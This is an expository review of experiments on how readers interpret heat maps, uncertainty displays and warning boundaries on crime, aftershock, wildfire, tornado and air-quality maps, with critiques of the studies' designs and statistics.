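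The thresholds apply to maps with a single colour per district. Smoothing gives neighbouring places similar values, so a heat map's *I* is high even when the events are random. A random heat map therefore does not look mixed up, and viewers lose one of the cues they relied on here.

An older study suggests that randomness is difficult to recognise even on a very simple map. Klippel and colleagues (2011), as summarised by Beecham and colleagues, showed people 90 two-colour grids of ten by ten cells. Some grids were clustered, some random and some more evenly mixed than chance would make them. People found the random grids harder to identify than the other two kinds. Their answers depended most on whether one colour covered more of the grid, even though that doesn't determine whether a grid is clustered.

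### Seeing numbers in noise

*Colour Blinded by the Noise* (Mason, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) examined how often people see something that isn't there. It adapted the Ishihara test for colour blindness, in which a person looks for a digit made of coloured dots among dots of another colour. Each image had about 1,000 circles, and each circle represented a map district with its own estimated value and margin of uncertainty. The 137 online participants could name a digit or answer that none was visible.

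Each person judged 125 images. In 25 of them, the circles in the digit came from the same distribution as the background, so there was no digit to find. People still reported one about 3% of the time, or roughly three false sightings for every four people. At that rate, someone who looks through 20 such images has a 46% chance of at least one false sighting, if each is independent of the others. An analyst who checks a dozen types of crime every month looks at far more than 20 images in a year.

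The real rate for heat maps is likely to be much higher than 3%. Random circles rarely form a convincing 7 because a digit has a definite shape, but a hotspot can have any shape and appear anywhere.

The other images contained a digit, and Mason and colleagues varied how much its values differed from the background and how uncertain each estimate was. On the plain version, which coloured each circle by its average value, people found the digit equally well whether the estimates were precise or so uncertain that a statistical test would often miss the difference. Like an ordinary heat map, the plain version doesn't show uncertainty.

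Giving uncertain circles a duller colour did not help, because people could still see the digit just as easily. Filling each circle with a sample of 50 plausible values worked better, either as a mosaic of tiny coloured pieces or blended into a single colour. Digits then faded as the uncertainty grew, roughly in line with the statistical tests, although they were a little too visible when the uncertainty was high and a little too faint when it was low. The blended version has a drawback for a public map, since the mixed colours no longer match anything in the legend.

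### Confidence and the choice of readers

None of these experiments measured overconfidence directly. That requires asking people how sure they are of each answer and comparing their confidence with how often they are right. A group that was 80% sure on average and right 24% of the time would be overconfident by 56 percentage points. Słomska-Przech and colleagues came closest by collecting ratings of difficulty, but a pupil can find a question easy and still doubt the answer, or rate it as easy for reasons unrelated to the question.

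Participants' comments in the study by Mason and colleagues show that some thought there was always supposed to be a digit and named one at the slightest hint, while others waited until they could make out the whole shape. Two people might therefore see the same thing in an image and give different answers, so a count of false sightings depends on both what people see and how much evidence they want before naming a digit. A police force that can send out only one extra patrol may want more evidence than a resident deciding which way to walk home.

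The line-up has a similar limitation. It can show that a viewer can tell the real map from random ones, but not what the viewer would have believed after seeing the real map alone, which is how residents and officials nearly always see it.

The participants were mostly pupils, students and online workers, with some librarians. They are reasonable stand-ins for people who come across a heat map on a news site, though the online workers were probably more practised than most people at on-screen tests. Beecham and colleagues accepted only workers who had completed more than 10,000 tasks with an approval rating of at least 99%, and most of their participants had a degree. By contrast, about half of the pupils said they used maps once a month or less, and 15% never used them. Nobody faced any consequences for wrong answers about the windmills.

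Officials differ from all these groups, but not always in ways that would make them better readers. Training may not be enough, since recent training in spatial clustering made relatively little difference to how well people recognised it in Klippel and colleagues' experiment. Mason and colleagues are more hopeful, because some of their participants came close to the results of the statistical tests while others did badly throughout, which suggests that people could learn the skill.

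Local knowledge is harder to allow for. The experiments used altered districts, unfamiliar census areas and abstract dots so that nobody could answer from memory. A sergeant who knows that a red patch lies over a reservoir would dismiss it at once, which no participant could do. But the sergeant might also be too quick to treat a chance cluster as real if the street has a bad reputation.

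## Experiments with forecast maps that show probability or uncertainty

The colour at each place on a forecast map usually shows a model's best estimate, although that estimate may be much more uncertain in some places than in others. Even a map of probabilities can hide these differences. After the 2016 Kaikōura earthquake, New Zealand's GNS Science published a map with a green zone where the chance of a damaging aftershock in the next month was above 30%. In *Effective uncertainty visualization for aftershock forecast maps*, Schneider, McDowell and colleagues note that the green could come from a low forecast with high uncertainty or a higher forecast with low uncertainty.

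Researchers often urge map-makers to show uncertainty as well. Schneider and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, and with two of them, most readers took uncertainty as a reason to worry less.

### Sure bets and surprises

Schneider and colleagues began by asking five emergency managers in Washington State what they would need from an aftershock forecast. The managers wanted to know where aftershocks almost certainly will or won't happen (the researchers call these "sure bets") and where the forecast is so uncertain that a bad surprise is possible.

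Aftershock counts can exceed a forecast by much more than they can fall short of it, because a count cannot go below zero but one aftershock can set off a sequence of its own. Suppose two places each have a forecast of one aftershock next week and ten equally likely outcomes.

| Place | Ten equally likely outcomes | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More certain | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
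| Less certain | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 10, 30 | 1 | 4.8 |

A map of the medians would give both places the same colour. But the less certain place has a 30% chance of four or more aftershocks, and the more certain place has no chance of that many. Someone deciding where to keep a rescue team ready should worry more about the less certain place, even though it is more likely to have no aftershocks.

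### Four versions of one forecast

The experiment ran online with 884 people in California, Oregon and Washington. Their maps showed an imaginary forecast for the week after a large earthquake, with the number of aftershocks above magnitude 2.5 in each of 400 grid cells. The colours ran from yellow for few aftershocks to red for many, and the maps had no roads or towns. Each person used one of four designs:

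- **Forecast alone:** a single map of the best estimates, which is the usual practice.
- **Separate certainty map:** the same map beside a second one in three greys, with darker grey for more certain forecasts.
- **Faded colours:** a single map whose colours fade towards white where the forecast is less certain.
- **Bounds:** an "optimistic" map and a "pessimistic" map, showing the lowest and highest numbers reasonably likely at each place. Readers have to work out the uncertainty from the difference between the two.

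The researchers set the bounds two standard deviations below and above the best estimate. These bounds are approximate, because the method treats errors in both directions as equally large.

All participants first read that where the forecast was uncertain, many more aftershocks than forecast could occur. They then had to answer a question about this correctly. Of the 1,392 people who agreed to take part, 941 got through the opening questions. As in the colour experiments, the results therefore probably exclude many of the people who were worst at reading the maps.

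The remaining participants read the maps well, but they were least accurate about certainty when the maps used bounds. When asked for the forecast at a marked place, they were right in 89–93% of trials, depending on the design. They correctly identified how certain that forecast was in 95% of trials with the separate certainty map, 88% with faded colours and 83% with bounds. When given the harder task of finding a place with a given forecast and level of certainty, they got the certainty right in 96%, 87% and 70% of trials respectively.

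In the main task, people looked at two marked places and predicted which would have more aftershocks the next week. In sure-bet trials, both forecasts were certain but one was higher, and people chose the higher one 92–98% of the time. In surprise trials, the forecasts were equal but one was less certain. The table shows how often people expected more aftershocks at the less certain place.

| Design | All surprise trials | Trials with low forecasts |
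|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 52% | 86% |
| Separate certainty map | 23% | 27% |
| Faded colours | 13% | 14% |
| Bounds | 59% | 88% |

Compared with the forecast alone, the separate certainty map made people choose the less certain place 29 percentage points less often, and faded colours made them choose it 39 points less often. Bounds made them choose it 7 points more often. With faded colours, 76% of people chose the more certain place in at least 11 of the 12 surprise trials, and 68% did so with the separate certainty map. They were following a rule rather than guessing, and the rule contradicted the instructions they had read.

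How bad a mistake this was depends on the trial. Schneider and colleagues count the less certain place as the right answer only when both forecasts are low. When both are high, a reader has to weigh a place that will almost certainly be bad against one that might be even worse. Even with low forecasts, the choice can be close. If the two places in the example above have independent outcomes, the less certain one has more aftershocks 42% of the time, the more certain one has more 36% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time. Choosing the more certain place once is therefore a small error, but choosing it almost every time is harder to defend, because it suggests that the person took uncertainty to mean fewer aftershocks.

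The results for low forecasts also weaken the case for the bounds. People who saw the forecast alone chose the less certain place 86% of the time, even though they had no information about uncertainty. Something else must have drawn them to it, perhaps its position relative to the red areas, since the position of the two places also affected choices in other trials. Adding the bounds raised this figure by only 1.7 points (95% confidence interval −3.3 to 7.2). Readers may well have understood the bounds, but a starting point of 86% left little room for improvement. A better test would use each pair of places twice and swap which one was uncertain. The harm from the other two designs is much clearer, because they reversed a choice that most people otherwise got right, even if only by luck.

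People also rated their confidence in each choice on a six-point scale from "completely guessing" to "completely sure". In the surprise trials, median confidence was two points higher with any of the three designs that showed uncertainty than with the forecast alone, even though showing uncertainty is supposed to make readers more careful. With faded colours or a separate certainty map, confidence was also at least a point higher when people chose the more certain place than when they chose the less certain one. For low forecasts, the more certain place was the wrong choice, so people were more confident when they were wrong, which is consistent with overconfidence.

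### Why the uncertain place seemed safer

Schneider and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between the bounds and the other designs. One is that people who saw the bounds focused on the pessimistic map and ignored the optimistic one. An experiment by Nadav-Greenberg and colleagues (2008) offers some precedent. People predicted stronger winds when they saw a worst-case map than when they saw other displays of uncertainty.

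Some of the aftershock trials count against this explanation, though. In these trials, both places were red on the pessimistic map, but on the optimistic map the less certain place was yellow and the other was red. Someone who looked only at the pessimistic map would have seen a tie. But 7% or fewer chose the less certain place, so nearly everyone must have used the optimistic map too.

Another explanation is that readers took low certainty as a sign of a poor forecast and gave that forecast less weight. The wording may have encouraged this, because the faded and separate maps described certainty as low, medium or high, while the bounds used numbers. Earlier research outside mapping had found that verbal labels can make information seem less reliable than numerical ranges do. But distrust is an incomplete explanation, because doubting a forecast of few aftershocks is no reason to expect even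 fewer.

Colour could explain why two of the designs misled people. Both showed less certain places in paler shades, so the dark-is-more bias would make those places look as if they had fewer aftershocks. The design with a separate grey certainty map is a partial test of this, because it left the forecast's colours unchanged. It still misled people, though by about ten points less than the design that faded the colours. Either the paleness of the certainty map affected how people judged the forecast map, or colour was only part of the reason.

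A few changes to the experiment would help tell these explanations apart. If the researchers reversed the greys so that dark meant uncertain, the dark-is-more bias should push people towards the uncertain place, while distrust of a poor forecast should have the same effect as before. Replacing "low certainty" with a range of numbers, while keeping the colours the same, would test the effect of the wording. Showing some people only the pessimistic map would show how much the bounds depend on it. Schneider and colleagues suggest using patterns or other overlays that don't rely on light and dark.

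### Whether to leave before a wildfire

A series of wildfire experiments provides some support for the colour explanation. Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Risks*, asked people to imagine living in a cabin with a fire nearby. On each of 135 trials, participants learned the probability that the fire would reach the cabin, from either a sentence or a coloured map, and decided whether to stay or leave. They earned 5 cents for a correct decision, paid 2 cents whenever they left, and lost 10 cents if they stayed and the cabin burned.

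These payments make it possible to work out the best strategy. If *p* is the probability that the cabin burns, the average earnings in cents are

$$\text{leave: } 5p - 2 \qquad\qquad \text{stay: } 5(1-p) - 10p = 5 - 15p$$

The two are equal when *p* is 0.35. The most detailed maps gave the probability in ten-point ranges, such as 30–40%, so the best rule was to leave when the range started at 40% or higher. The nine ranges from 10–20% to 90–100% came up equally often, so someone who always followed the rule would have left in six out of nine trials, or 67%.

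In all three experiments, people left more often after reading a sentence than after seeing a map, and least often after seeing a map on which a single colour faded as the probability fell. Matzen and colleagues found the same effect with orange and with blue, and clear borders between the bands of colour only partly removed it.

In *Transparent Risks Revisited*, Matzen (2025) tried to separate the effect of darkness from the possibility that pale bands may be hard to tell apart. In the first of three new experiments, 96 people used some maps on which darker orange meant a higher probability and others on which it meant a lower one. When the bands had no borders, participants chose to leave in 57% of trials if the low-probability bands were pale and 63% if they were dark. With borders, the difference almost disappeared, so difficulty telling the bands apart could still explain the results.

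In the second experiment, Matzen shuffled the colours so that light and dark bands alternated, which made neighbouring bands easy to distinguish even without borders. Two groups of 30 people saw opposite versions, with each probability range dark for one group and light for the other. People left more often when the cabin was in a dark band, even though the legend gave the right numbers, nobody was in a hurry and mistakes cost money. The difference was statistically significant for most of the probability ranges.

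An unexpected colour scale changed people's decisions in Matzen's experiments, whereas in the experiments with animal sightings it mainly slowed them down. But Matzen's shuffled scales were much stranger than any a fire service would publish, and they made the legend harder to use. The effect was smaller with a dark background map in the third experiment. When each probability range was tested separately, the effect there was significant only around 40–55%, where the choice between staying and leaving is fairly close.

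Colour showed the probability of fire in Matzen's wildfire maps, while paleness in the aftershock maps meant that the forecast was uncertain. The wildfire results therefore show that darkness can affect how people judge danger, but not that it caused the aftershock results.

Other studies of colour and danger have produced conflicting results. Ash, Schumann and Bowser (2014), in *Tornado Warning Trade-Offs*, surveyed university students about how afraid they would be, and how likely to protect themselves, under different tornado warning maps. According to Schneider and colleagues, the students were more willing to act with shades of red that grew paler as the probability fell than with rainbow colours or a plain outline. In a bushfire experiment by Cheong and colleagues (2016), people also left more often with a fading map than with one in several hues. Matzen and colleagues expected to repeat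 that result but found the reverse. Their fading map was blue instead of grey, and their multi-hue map used a different set of hues, so the effect of fading may depend on what it is compared with.

### Boundaries as the edge of danger

Many forecast maps show an outline instead of a colour surface, and analysts also draw outlines on heat maps to mark hotspots. Readers make the boundary error when they assume that everything inside the outline is threatened and everything outside it is safe.

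The best-known case is the cone that American forecasters draw around the expected path of a hurricane. Only about two-thirds of storm tracks are likely to stay inside it. *Effect of Geospatial Uncertainty Borderization on Users' Heuristic Reasoning* (Libertini, Chuprikova and Meng, 2021) describes an experiment by Cox and colleagues (2013) in which people consistently judged places outside the cone completely safe. A later experiment by Ruginski and colleagues (2016) suggested that people are less likely to make this mistake when the cone has a fuzzy edge or when the map shows a set of possible tracks as separate lines.

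Maps that show separate storm tracks can also mislead people. Padilla and colleagues (2017) asked people whether to move an oil rig out of the way of a hurricane, and varied the rig's position between trials. According to Schneider and colleagues' summary, people shown the cone were influenced by whether the rig was inside it, and people shown the tracks were influenced by whether one ran directly over the rig. The tracks are only a sample of the paths the storm could take, and another sample would put the lines in slightly different places, so a rig in a narrow gap between two lines is in about as much danger as one directly under a line.

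Libertini and colleagues tested how a boundary affects people's judgements of a hazard that changes more gradually from place to place. They showed 61 people maps of air pollution in north-western Italy with four homes marked. Homes A and B were outside the area where fine dust exceeded a health limit of 20 micrograms per cubic metre, and homes C and D were inside it. People rated the homes from 1 (worst) to 10 (best) and rated their confidence on a similar scale.

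| How the map showed the polluted area | A | B | C | D | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sharp line | 8.28 | 6.00 | 1.94 | 1.38 | 7.47 |
| Three zones with sharp lines | 7.31 | 6.07 | 2.72 | 1.55 | 6.72 |
| One fuzzy edge | 7.31 | 5.00 | 3.09 | 1.66 | 7.34 |
| A gradient over the whole map | 7.24 | 6.07 | 4.10 | 2.21 | 6.86 |

The ratings fell by about four points between homes B and C when one sharp line separated them, and by about two when the map used a fuzzy edge or a full gradient. The pollution was the same on all the maps, so the sharp line roughly doubled the apparent difference between the two homes. People were also most confident with the single sharp line, which gave the least information about how pollution varied on either side of it.

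Some of the drop between B and C was reasonable, since the line marked a health limit. It also made sense to rate A above B, because pollution usually declines gradually and B was closer to the polluted area. The mistake is to treat 19 micrograms as safe and 21 as dangerous. Still, two-thirds of respondents thought the map with three sharp zones was more useful than the full gradient, and one complained that the "subtle gradient" made the differences hard to work out.

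A second set of maps, of avalanche danger near a Swiss village, produced few clear differences between designs. Libertini and colleagues suspect that people had settled on their ratings by then, since these maps always came last.

People shown only the outline of a warning area seem to imagine a heat map inside it, with the highest probability in the middle. Jon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptions and Reactions to Tornado Warning Polygons*, asked 145 people to judge the chance of a tornado strike at places in and around the outlined area of a warning. With a plain outline, they put the highest chance at the centre. With a colour gradient, they also gave a high chance to the edge nearest the storm. In experiments with 5,564 Americans, Klockow and McPherson (2014), in *The effect of warning design on subjective risk estimates*, likewise found that people read uncertainty into definite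 warnings according to distance.

Readers can still form their own probabilities when a map leaves them out. The centre of a tornado warning area is a particularly poor guess at where a tornado is most likely, because the area usually extends ahead of the storm, and the storm may be at one end.

### Probabilities as definite forecasts

Joslyn and Savelli, psychologists who study weather forecasts, describe a different mistake, which they call the deterministic construal error. Readers make it when they take a statement about what might happen as a description of what will happen. *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples. Some people take a 30% chance of rain to mean that it will rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area. When a forecast gave a range for the overnight low temperature, some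 took one end as the daytime high and the other as the overnight low. Many people also take the hurricane cone as the area that the winds will cover.

In all these readings, the reader replaces a hard question with an easier one. To think about a 30% chance of rain, a reader has to consider both rain and no rain, while rain over 30% of the area is a single outcome to picture. The mistake is especially easy to make on a map because weather maps often use similar colours for the strength of wind or rain. A reader may see orange and assume a stronger storm without checking the legend.

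Gulacsik and colleagues tested this with 489 students, who followed 40 imaginary storms through seven updates each. Some students got a coloured bar showing the chance that a tornado would hit their home, and others got numbers, both, or the words "watch" and "warning". None saw a map. At every update, the students marked how likely they thought a hit was on a line from "impossible" to "certain". The table gives the average overestimate when the true chance was between 25 and 40%.

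| What the students saw | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| Orange bar | 42 points |
| "Warning" | 34 points |
| Orange bar with the range 25–40% | 34 points |
| The range 25–40% alone | 25 points |
| The exact percentage | 18 points |

People who saw only the orange bar were bound to do badly, because all they knew was that warmer colours meant a higher chance. It is fairer to compare the two groups who saw the range. Both had the same numbers, but adding the orange bar raised the overestimate from 25 to 34 points. Even people who saw the exact percentage were 18 points too high. Perhaps they understood the number but still felt that a one-in-three chance of a tornado belonged well towards "certain".

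The students also rated how severe the damage would be. The instructions had said that every storm would have winds of 90 to 112 mph, so these ratings should have stayed the same. They varied with every format, but most with the coloured bar. The typical student's ratings had a standard deviation of 18.5 points with colour alone and 13.5 with exact percentages. Some students had taken a higher chance of a tornado to mean a stronger tornado. On a hazard map, the same mistake would lead a resident to think that a dark area will get worse shaking or thicker ash, when the colour shows only how likely the shaking or ash is.

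### Caution and confidence about air quality

Air-quality maps are well suited to testing the benefits of showing uncertainty, because their smooth surface is estimated from scattered sensors and can be quite wrong between them. In *Communicating Uncertainty and Risk in Air Quality Maps*, Preston and Ma (2020) showed 17 people six map versions of five real situations from northern California, most of them polluted by wildfire smoke. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they would cut back a planned run or bike ride, and from 1 to 5 how confident they were.

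| Map | Would cut back | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate only | 4.76 | 3.89 |
| Best estimate with sensor readings | 4.92 | 3.73 |
| Nine possible values as ordered squares at each place | 5.32 | 4.07 |
| Nine small maps, from best case to worst | 5.34 | 4.04 |
| The nine values as finely mixed dots | 5.59 | 4.04 |
| Best estimate with outlines of a worse case | 5.61 | 4.05 |

People were more cautious, and slightly more confident, with the four maps that showed uncertainty explicitly. Preston and Ma did not score answers as right or wrong, so their experiment does not show whether people made better decisions. The map with outlines added a worse possibility and no better one, so the extra caution there is unsurprising. With the mixed dots, some people had trouble matching the colours to the legend and mainly noticed "a lot of bad dots".

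The results for the nine small maps are stronger evidence for showing uncertainty, because those maps included good outcomes as well as bad ones. People using them often reasoned in proportions, such as by counting how many of the nine showed unhealthy air, and their answers varied less than with the ordinary maps. But the participants were all between 20 and 30, and 12 of the 17 were computer science students. They also saw the plain best estimates before any of the other maps, so practice may account for some of the difference. The definite-forecast error occurred in this study too, with some people thinking the outlines of the worse case showed where the pollution would spread later.

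In the aftershock experiment, people became more confident when a map showed more uncertainty. With the forecast alone, the two places in a surprise trial had the same colour, so people had little to base a choice on. Any extra information gave them a reason to choose, even if they misunderstood it. Libertini and colleagues found the opposite when they marked an area of uncertain data on their pollution maps. Average confidence fell from 7.47 to 7.16 with one sharp line, and from 6.86 to 6.28 with the full gradient. Those respondents could already tell the homes apart by colour or distance, so the marked area gave them a reason to doubt their judgement.

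### Which task, and compared with what

The case for showing probability is strongest when the alternative is a plain outline, because an outline doesn't show how the chance of a hazard varies inside it. In *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, Qin, Joslyn and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments comparing the usual outlined warning area with five formats that gave probabilities, two with colours and three with numbers alone. The formats with probabilities led to a better understanding of how likely a tornado was, and to more trust.

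A heat map of a forecast already shows how the danger varies from place to place, so adding uncertainty tells readers less that is new and is more likely to confuse them. Whether it is worth adding depends on the reader's task. For technical users who need to read the uncertainty accurately, Schneider and colleagues recommend a separate certainty map, and the results of their reading tasks support this well. For emergency managers who need to spot possible surprises, they recommend showing bounds. Bounds are a sound choice over fading the colours, but the experiment gives much weaker evidence that they are better than the forecast alone. The managers interviewed for the study did not take part in the experiment, and no one in it had to send out a rescue team or issue a warning.

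Gulacsik and colleagues report that people under time pressure in Cheong and colleagues' bushfire experiment made better decisions with a map in several hues, perhaps because distinct colours are quicker to match to a legend. So a map that does well in a test without time pressure may be a poor choice for an evacuation.

People in a hurry may also use less of the map than its maker expects. *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* tracked the eyes of 81 people near a New Zealand volcano while they used maps of an imaginary eruption. Some maps had zones graded from low to high hazard, and others showed a separate footprint for each hazard. The graded maps could make the threat seem greater and lead to more cautious decisions under pressure, but people could also pay less visual attention to them. If the only decision is whether to leave, a quick look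 at a large coloured zone may be enough. But someone choosing between two roads out of town needs to know which one a lava or mud flow could cut off, and a single graded zone may not show that.

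## Randomised surveys of residents shown crime maps

A police force can publish its crime figures as a table, a map with a dot for each crime, or a heat map. *Public Access to Crime Maps from Police Agencies* (2018) reports that by 2013, 26.5% of the American local police departments that answered a national survey offered the public street-level crime maps. To find out how the format affects people's sense of danger, researchers show the same crimes to randomly assigned groups, each in a different format. If the groups' sense of danger then differs by more than chance would explain, the format must be responsible.

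### Tables, symbols and heat maps in Redlands

In *Randomized Experimental Study of Sharing Crime Data with Citizens*, Groff, Kearley and colleagues (2005) tested 314 adult residents of Redlands, California, whom they recruited at a weekly evening event on a main street, on the university campus, at the community centre and at centres for older people. Everyone received information about the city's robberies and aggravated assaults from July to September 2002. Some saw a heat map of density, and others saw a graduated-symbol map, on which a larger symbol stands for more crimes. The rest got a table and a plain map showing which areas the figures covered.

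Participants rated how worried they would be about assault, robbery and theft in two areas of the city. Overall, people who saw either kind of crime map reported less fear than people who saw the table. For all three crimes, those who saw the symbol map were consistently the least afraid. The heat map's effect was less consistent and depended on the area.

Groff and colleagues also tested whether maps gave high-crime areas a bad reputation and found that they did not. Where responses differed significantly between formats, people who had seen a map were more willing to recommend that someone move into the area.

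One possible reason is that a table gives the total for an area without showing where the crimes happened. On a symbol map, a reader can see which streets have no symbols. On a heat map, the smoothing may spread colour over some of those streets. Ratcliffe (2002), in *Damned If You Don't, Damned If You Do*, warned that methods for combining crimes on public maps, used partly to protect victims' privacy, can make low-crime areas seem to have a "greater risk". This might explain why the heat map had different effects in the two areas, but the experiment did not test it.

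The irregular result does not necessarily mean the heat map worked badly. If one area was more dangerous than the other, a good map should make people more worried about that area and less worried about the other. A format that lowers fear everywhere may reassure people regardless of the actual risk.

The size of the groups limits what the experiment could detect. With *n* people in each of two groups, a difference between their averages usually becomes significant when it exceeds about

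$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

standard deviations. If the three Redlands groups were about equal, each had 105 people and the threshold was 0.27. On a five-point worry scale with a standard deviation of 1, that is about a quarter of a point, so a slight stigma could have gone unnoticed. The recruiting may also have missed the most fearful residents, who are probably less likely to attend an evening street event. A study of Britain's online crime maps, which iRevolutions' *Does Digital Crime Mapping Work* summarises, complained that the only research on how crime maps affect the public came from a small American convenience sample.

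### Dots in an imaginary city

An experiment in Portland, Oregon, which Bonn, Henning and colleagues presented in 2015, produced a different ranking. The Oregon Knowledge Bank, a state website, describes the design. The researchers used data on violent crimes in Portland to make maps of a police precinct in an invented city. The participants, 161 students and 112 people from a community mailing list, imagined living in the precinct. Each saw one of six maps, which showed either a low or a high level of crime as total counts, dots or density.

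People who saw the high-crime maps felt less safe, had less confidence in the police and trusted their neighbours less, so they were responding to the information. All three measures were also lower among people who saw dots than among people who saw the same crimes as counts or as a heat map. The researchers had expected both the dot map and the heat map to reassure people more than the counts did.

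With about 91 people per format, a difference between two formats had to reach roughly 0.29 standard deviations to be significant, so the effect of the dots was probably not trivial. The heat map did not differ significantly from the counts, but the survey could easily have missed a difference smaller than that.

The symbol map was the most reassuring format in Redlands, while the dot map was the most alarming in Portland. Both mark places instead of spreading colour over them, but a symbol map uses one larger symbol where a dot map may have 50 dots. The researchers suggest that seeing hundreds or thousands of dots may make people more afraid. The Redlands maps also covered only three months of two types of crime. Nobody has separated these explanations, which would require comparing maps in the same style with different numbers of marks.

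Wuschke, Henning and Stewart (2021), in *Dots Versus Density*, also found that whether a map shows dots or density affects how people judge safety, police performance and the quality of a neighbourhood. They ask police forces to design public maps carefully and consistently. If a force switched from dots to a heat map from one year to the next, residents might feel safer even though crime had not changed.

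### Felt and reasoned risk at a pick-up place

Someone can feel uneasy about a street and still judge that an incident there is unlikely. Berryessa and Caplan (2020), in *Cognitive and Affective Processing of Risk Information*, measured both unease and judged likelihood in 800 American online workers, who imagined walking to meet a hired car in "Anytown" at one of four pick-up places, all a quarter of a mile away. The danger was being hit by a car, not crime, but police use the same formats to present both risks.

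Everyone learned that 216 crashes involving pedestrians had happened in the area. A control group learned nothing more. The others also learned how many crashes had happened near each place, from plain numbers, a table, one of three kinds of chart, a heat map, or a map with the streets shaded by number of crashes. The heat maps and shaded-street maps came in colour (green to red) and in grey, and everyone had either a street map or a satellite photograph of the area.

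Berryessa and Caplan scored reasoned risk from 1 to 100 by multiplying a rating of the chance of a crash by a rating of its seriousness. They scored felt risk from 1 to 10 by averaging ratings of worry, uncertainty, fear and negative feelings.

| Pick-up place | Crashes | Reasoned risk: control group | Reasoned risk: informed groups | Felt risk: control group | Felt risk: informed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
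| West | 21 | 25.9 | 18.1 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| South | 43 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| North | 67 | 25.3 | 36.3 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| East | 85 | 25.2 | 50.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

The average ratings for both kinds of risk rise steadily with the number of crashes, so they don't give much support to Berryessa and Caplan's conclusion that people made an almost "black and white" distinction between the place with the fewest crashes and the other three. South had 43 crashes, below the average of 54 for the four places, so the figure should have slightly reassured anyone who knew only the total. Yet people who learned it rated South as more dangerous than the control group did. Seeing a specific number of crashes, or a coloured patch, may make a danger seem more real even when the number is below average.

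Most formats gave similar results, but the colour heat map had an effect that depended on what lay underneath it. These are the ratings for East, the place with the most crashes:

| Format | Reasoned risk | Felt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Colour heat map on a street map | 50.8 | 7.8 |
| Colour heat map on a satellite photograph | 35.9 | 6.1 |
| The 16 other combinations | 47.5 to 55.1 | 5.7 to 6.8 |

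On the street map, the heat map made people feel more afraid without changing their reasoned risk. On the photograph, it lowered their reasoned risk and left their feelings roughly unchanged. With either background, people were no more or less willing to be picked up at East. Berryessa and Caplan suggest that the colours and the photograph together made the dangerous places easier to recognise and dismiss, but also that the photograph may have triggered people's preconceptions about such places. They had not predicted this pattern, and each combination had only about 40 people, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone designs a map around it.

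The grey shaded streets on the satellite photograph caused a clearer problem. People with that map gave West a reasoned risk of 35.7, about the same as North's 35.3, although West had less than a third as many crashes. Their willingness to be picked up at West was 39.8 out of 100, while every other combination scored between 57 and 69. As Berryessa and Caplan suggest, the grey lines were probably hard to see against the photograph. The map showed the right order of the four places and many readers missed it, so this was a misreading and not just a difference in mood.

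At the end, some people learned that the 216 crashes were 5% of the city's total and others that they were 75%. Neither figure changed their choices, which was sensible because the comparison between the four places stays the same. The researchers did not ask people to rate risk or fear again, though those ratings might have changed.

Felt risk correlated with choices at least as strongly as reasoned risk did. For West, the rank correlation with willingness to be picked up there was −0.59 for felt risk and −0.42 for reasoned risk. These correlations cannot show that fear caused the choices, because the researchers randomly assigned the formats but not the feelings. Someone who had already chosen West might have rated it less frightening for that reason.

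### Maps of people's own neighbourhoods

Anytown and the Portland precinct were unfamiliar to participants, who had little information besides the map. A much larger English trial used maps of the areas where participants lived. In the summer of 2009, the National Policing Improvement Agency randomly assigned more than 7,400 people to see local crime maps, information about local policing, both or neither. *Perceptions of the policing and crime mapping 'Trailblazers'*, a Home Office report by Ray, Davidson and colleagues, describes the maps as screenshots of the previous month's rates of recorded crime and anti-social behaviour.

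The maps did not make people more worried about becoming a victim. With about 1,870 people in each group, the trial could detect a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so this is a much more informative null result than any from Redlands or Portland. Its summaries disagree about whether the maps changed how likely people thought they were to become victims. Straight Statistics' *Behind the headlines* lists this among six perceptions that stayed the same, while Ray and colleagues write that the maps made people more aware of the possibility. (A reader of Straight Statistics argued, from the trial's own appendix, that the article had got a different result backwards.)

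People looked at the maps for an average of 55 seconds, which may not be enough to change their minds about streets they walk along every day. A map could also reassure people in quiet areas and alarm people in busy ones, which might leave average worry unchanged even though many readers have learned something.

A survey reported by Professional Security fits part of this explanation. In areas with relatively little crime, 83% of people who had used an online crime map in the past year thought local crime was below average, compared with 65% of other people. That answer was roughly right. In high-crime areas, map use was unrelated to people's views. Respondents chose whether to use a map, though, and those who look up crime figures may already know more about their area.

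### Fear and misreading

The Portland dots raised fear without any change in the crimes, but the experiment can't show whether they misled people, because it had no correct level of fear to compare the answers with. Suppose a precinct has 20,000 residents, 100 of whom are robbed in a year, so the average chance of being robbed is 0.5%. If people shown a dot map estimate 5% and people shown a heat map estimate 2%, both groups are too high and the dot-map group is further off. If the estimates are 0.5% and 0.1%, the dot-map group is more frightened but has read the map correctly. A fear rating of 4 out of 5 would fit either case.

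Ratcliffe writes that most groups in society are more afraid of crime than is realistic. If so, a format that lowers fear would usually make people's fear more realistic. This argument is reasonable for a city as a whole but weaker for a particular street. A resident of the most dangerous block in the precinct may need to be more worried, and a format that calms everyone would make that resident's judgement worse.

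A heat map shows where crimes are concentrated and a single total doesn't, so careful readers of each could reasonably reach different conclusions. A better test of a format is whether people can use it to tell dangerous places from safer ones. Researchers can run a version of this test with the Portland design by checking which format produces the largest gap in felt safety between the low-crime and high-crime groups. If dots lowered felt safety equally in both groups, they would have added alarm without helping people distinguish the two levels of crime.

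None of the questions described for these experiments asked whether the map showed counts or rates, so the experiments cannot show how often people mistake density for risk. Berryessa and Caplan confuse the two in their own experiment, treating the place with the most crashes as the riskiest without saying how many people walk there. If 85,000 people had walked to East and 7,000 to West while the crashes accumulated, the rates would be 1 and 3 crashes per 1,000 walkers. West, the popular choice, would then have been the most dangerous for each person who walked there.

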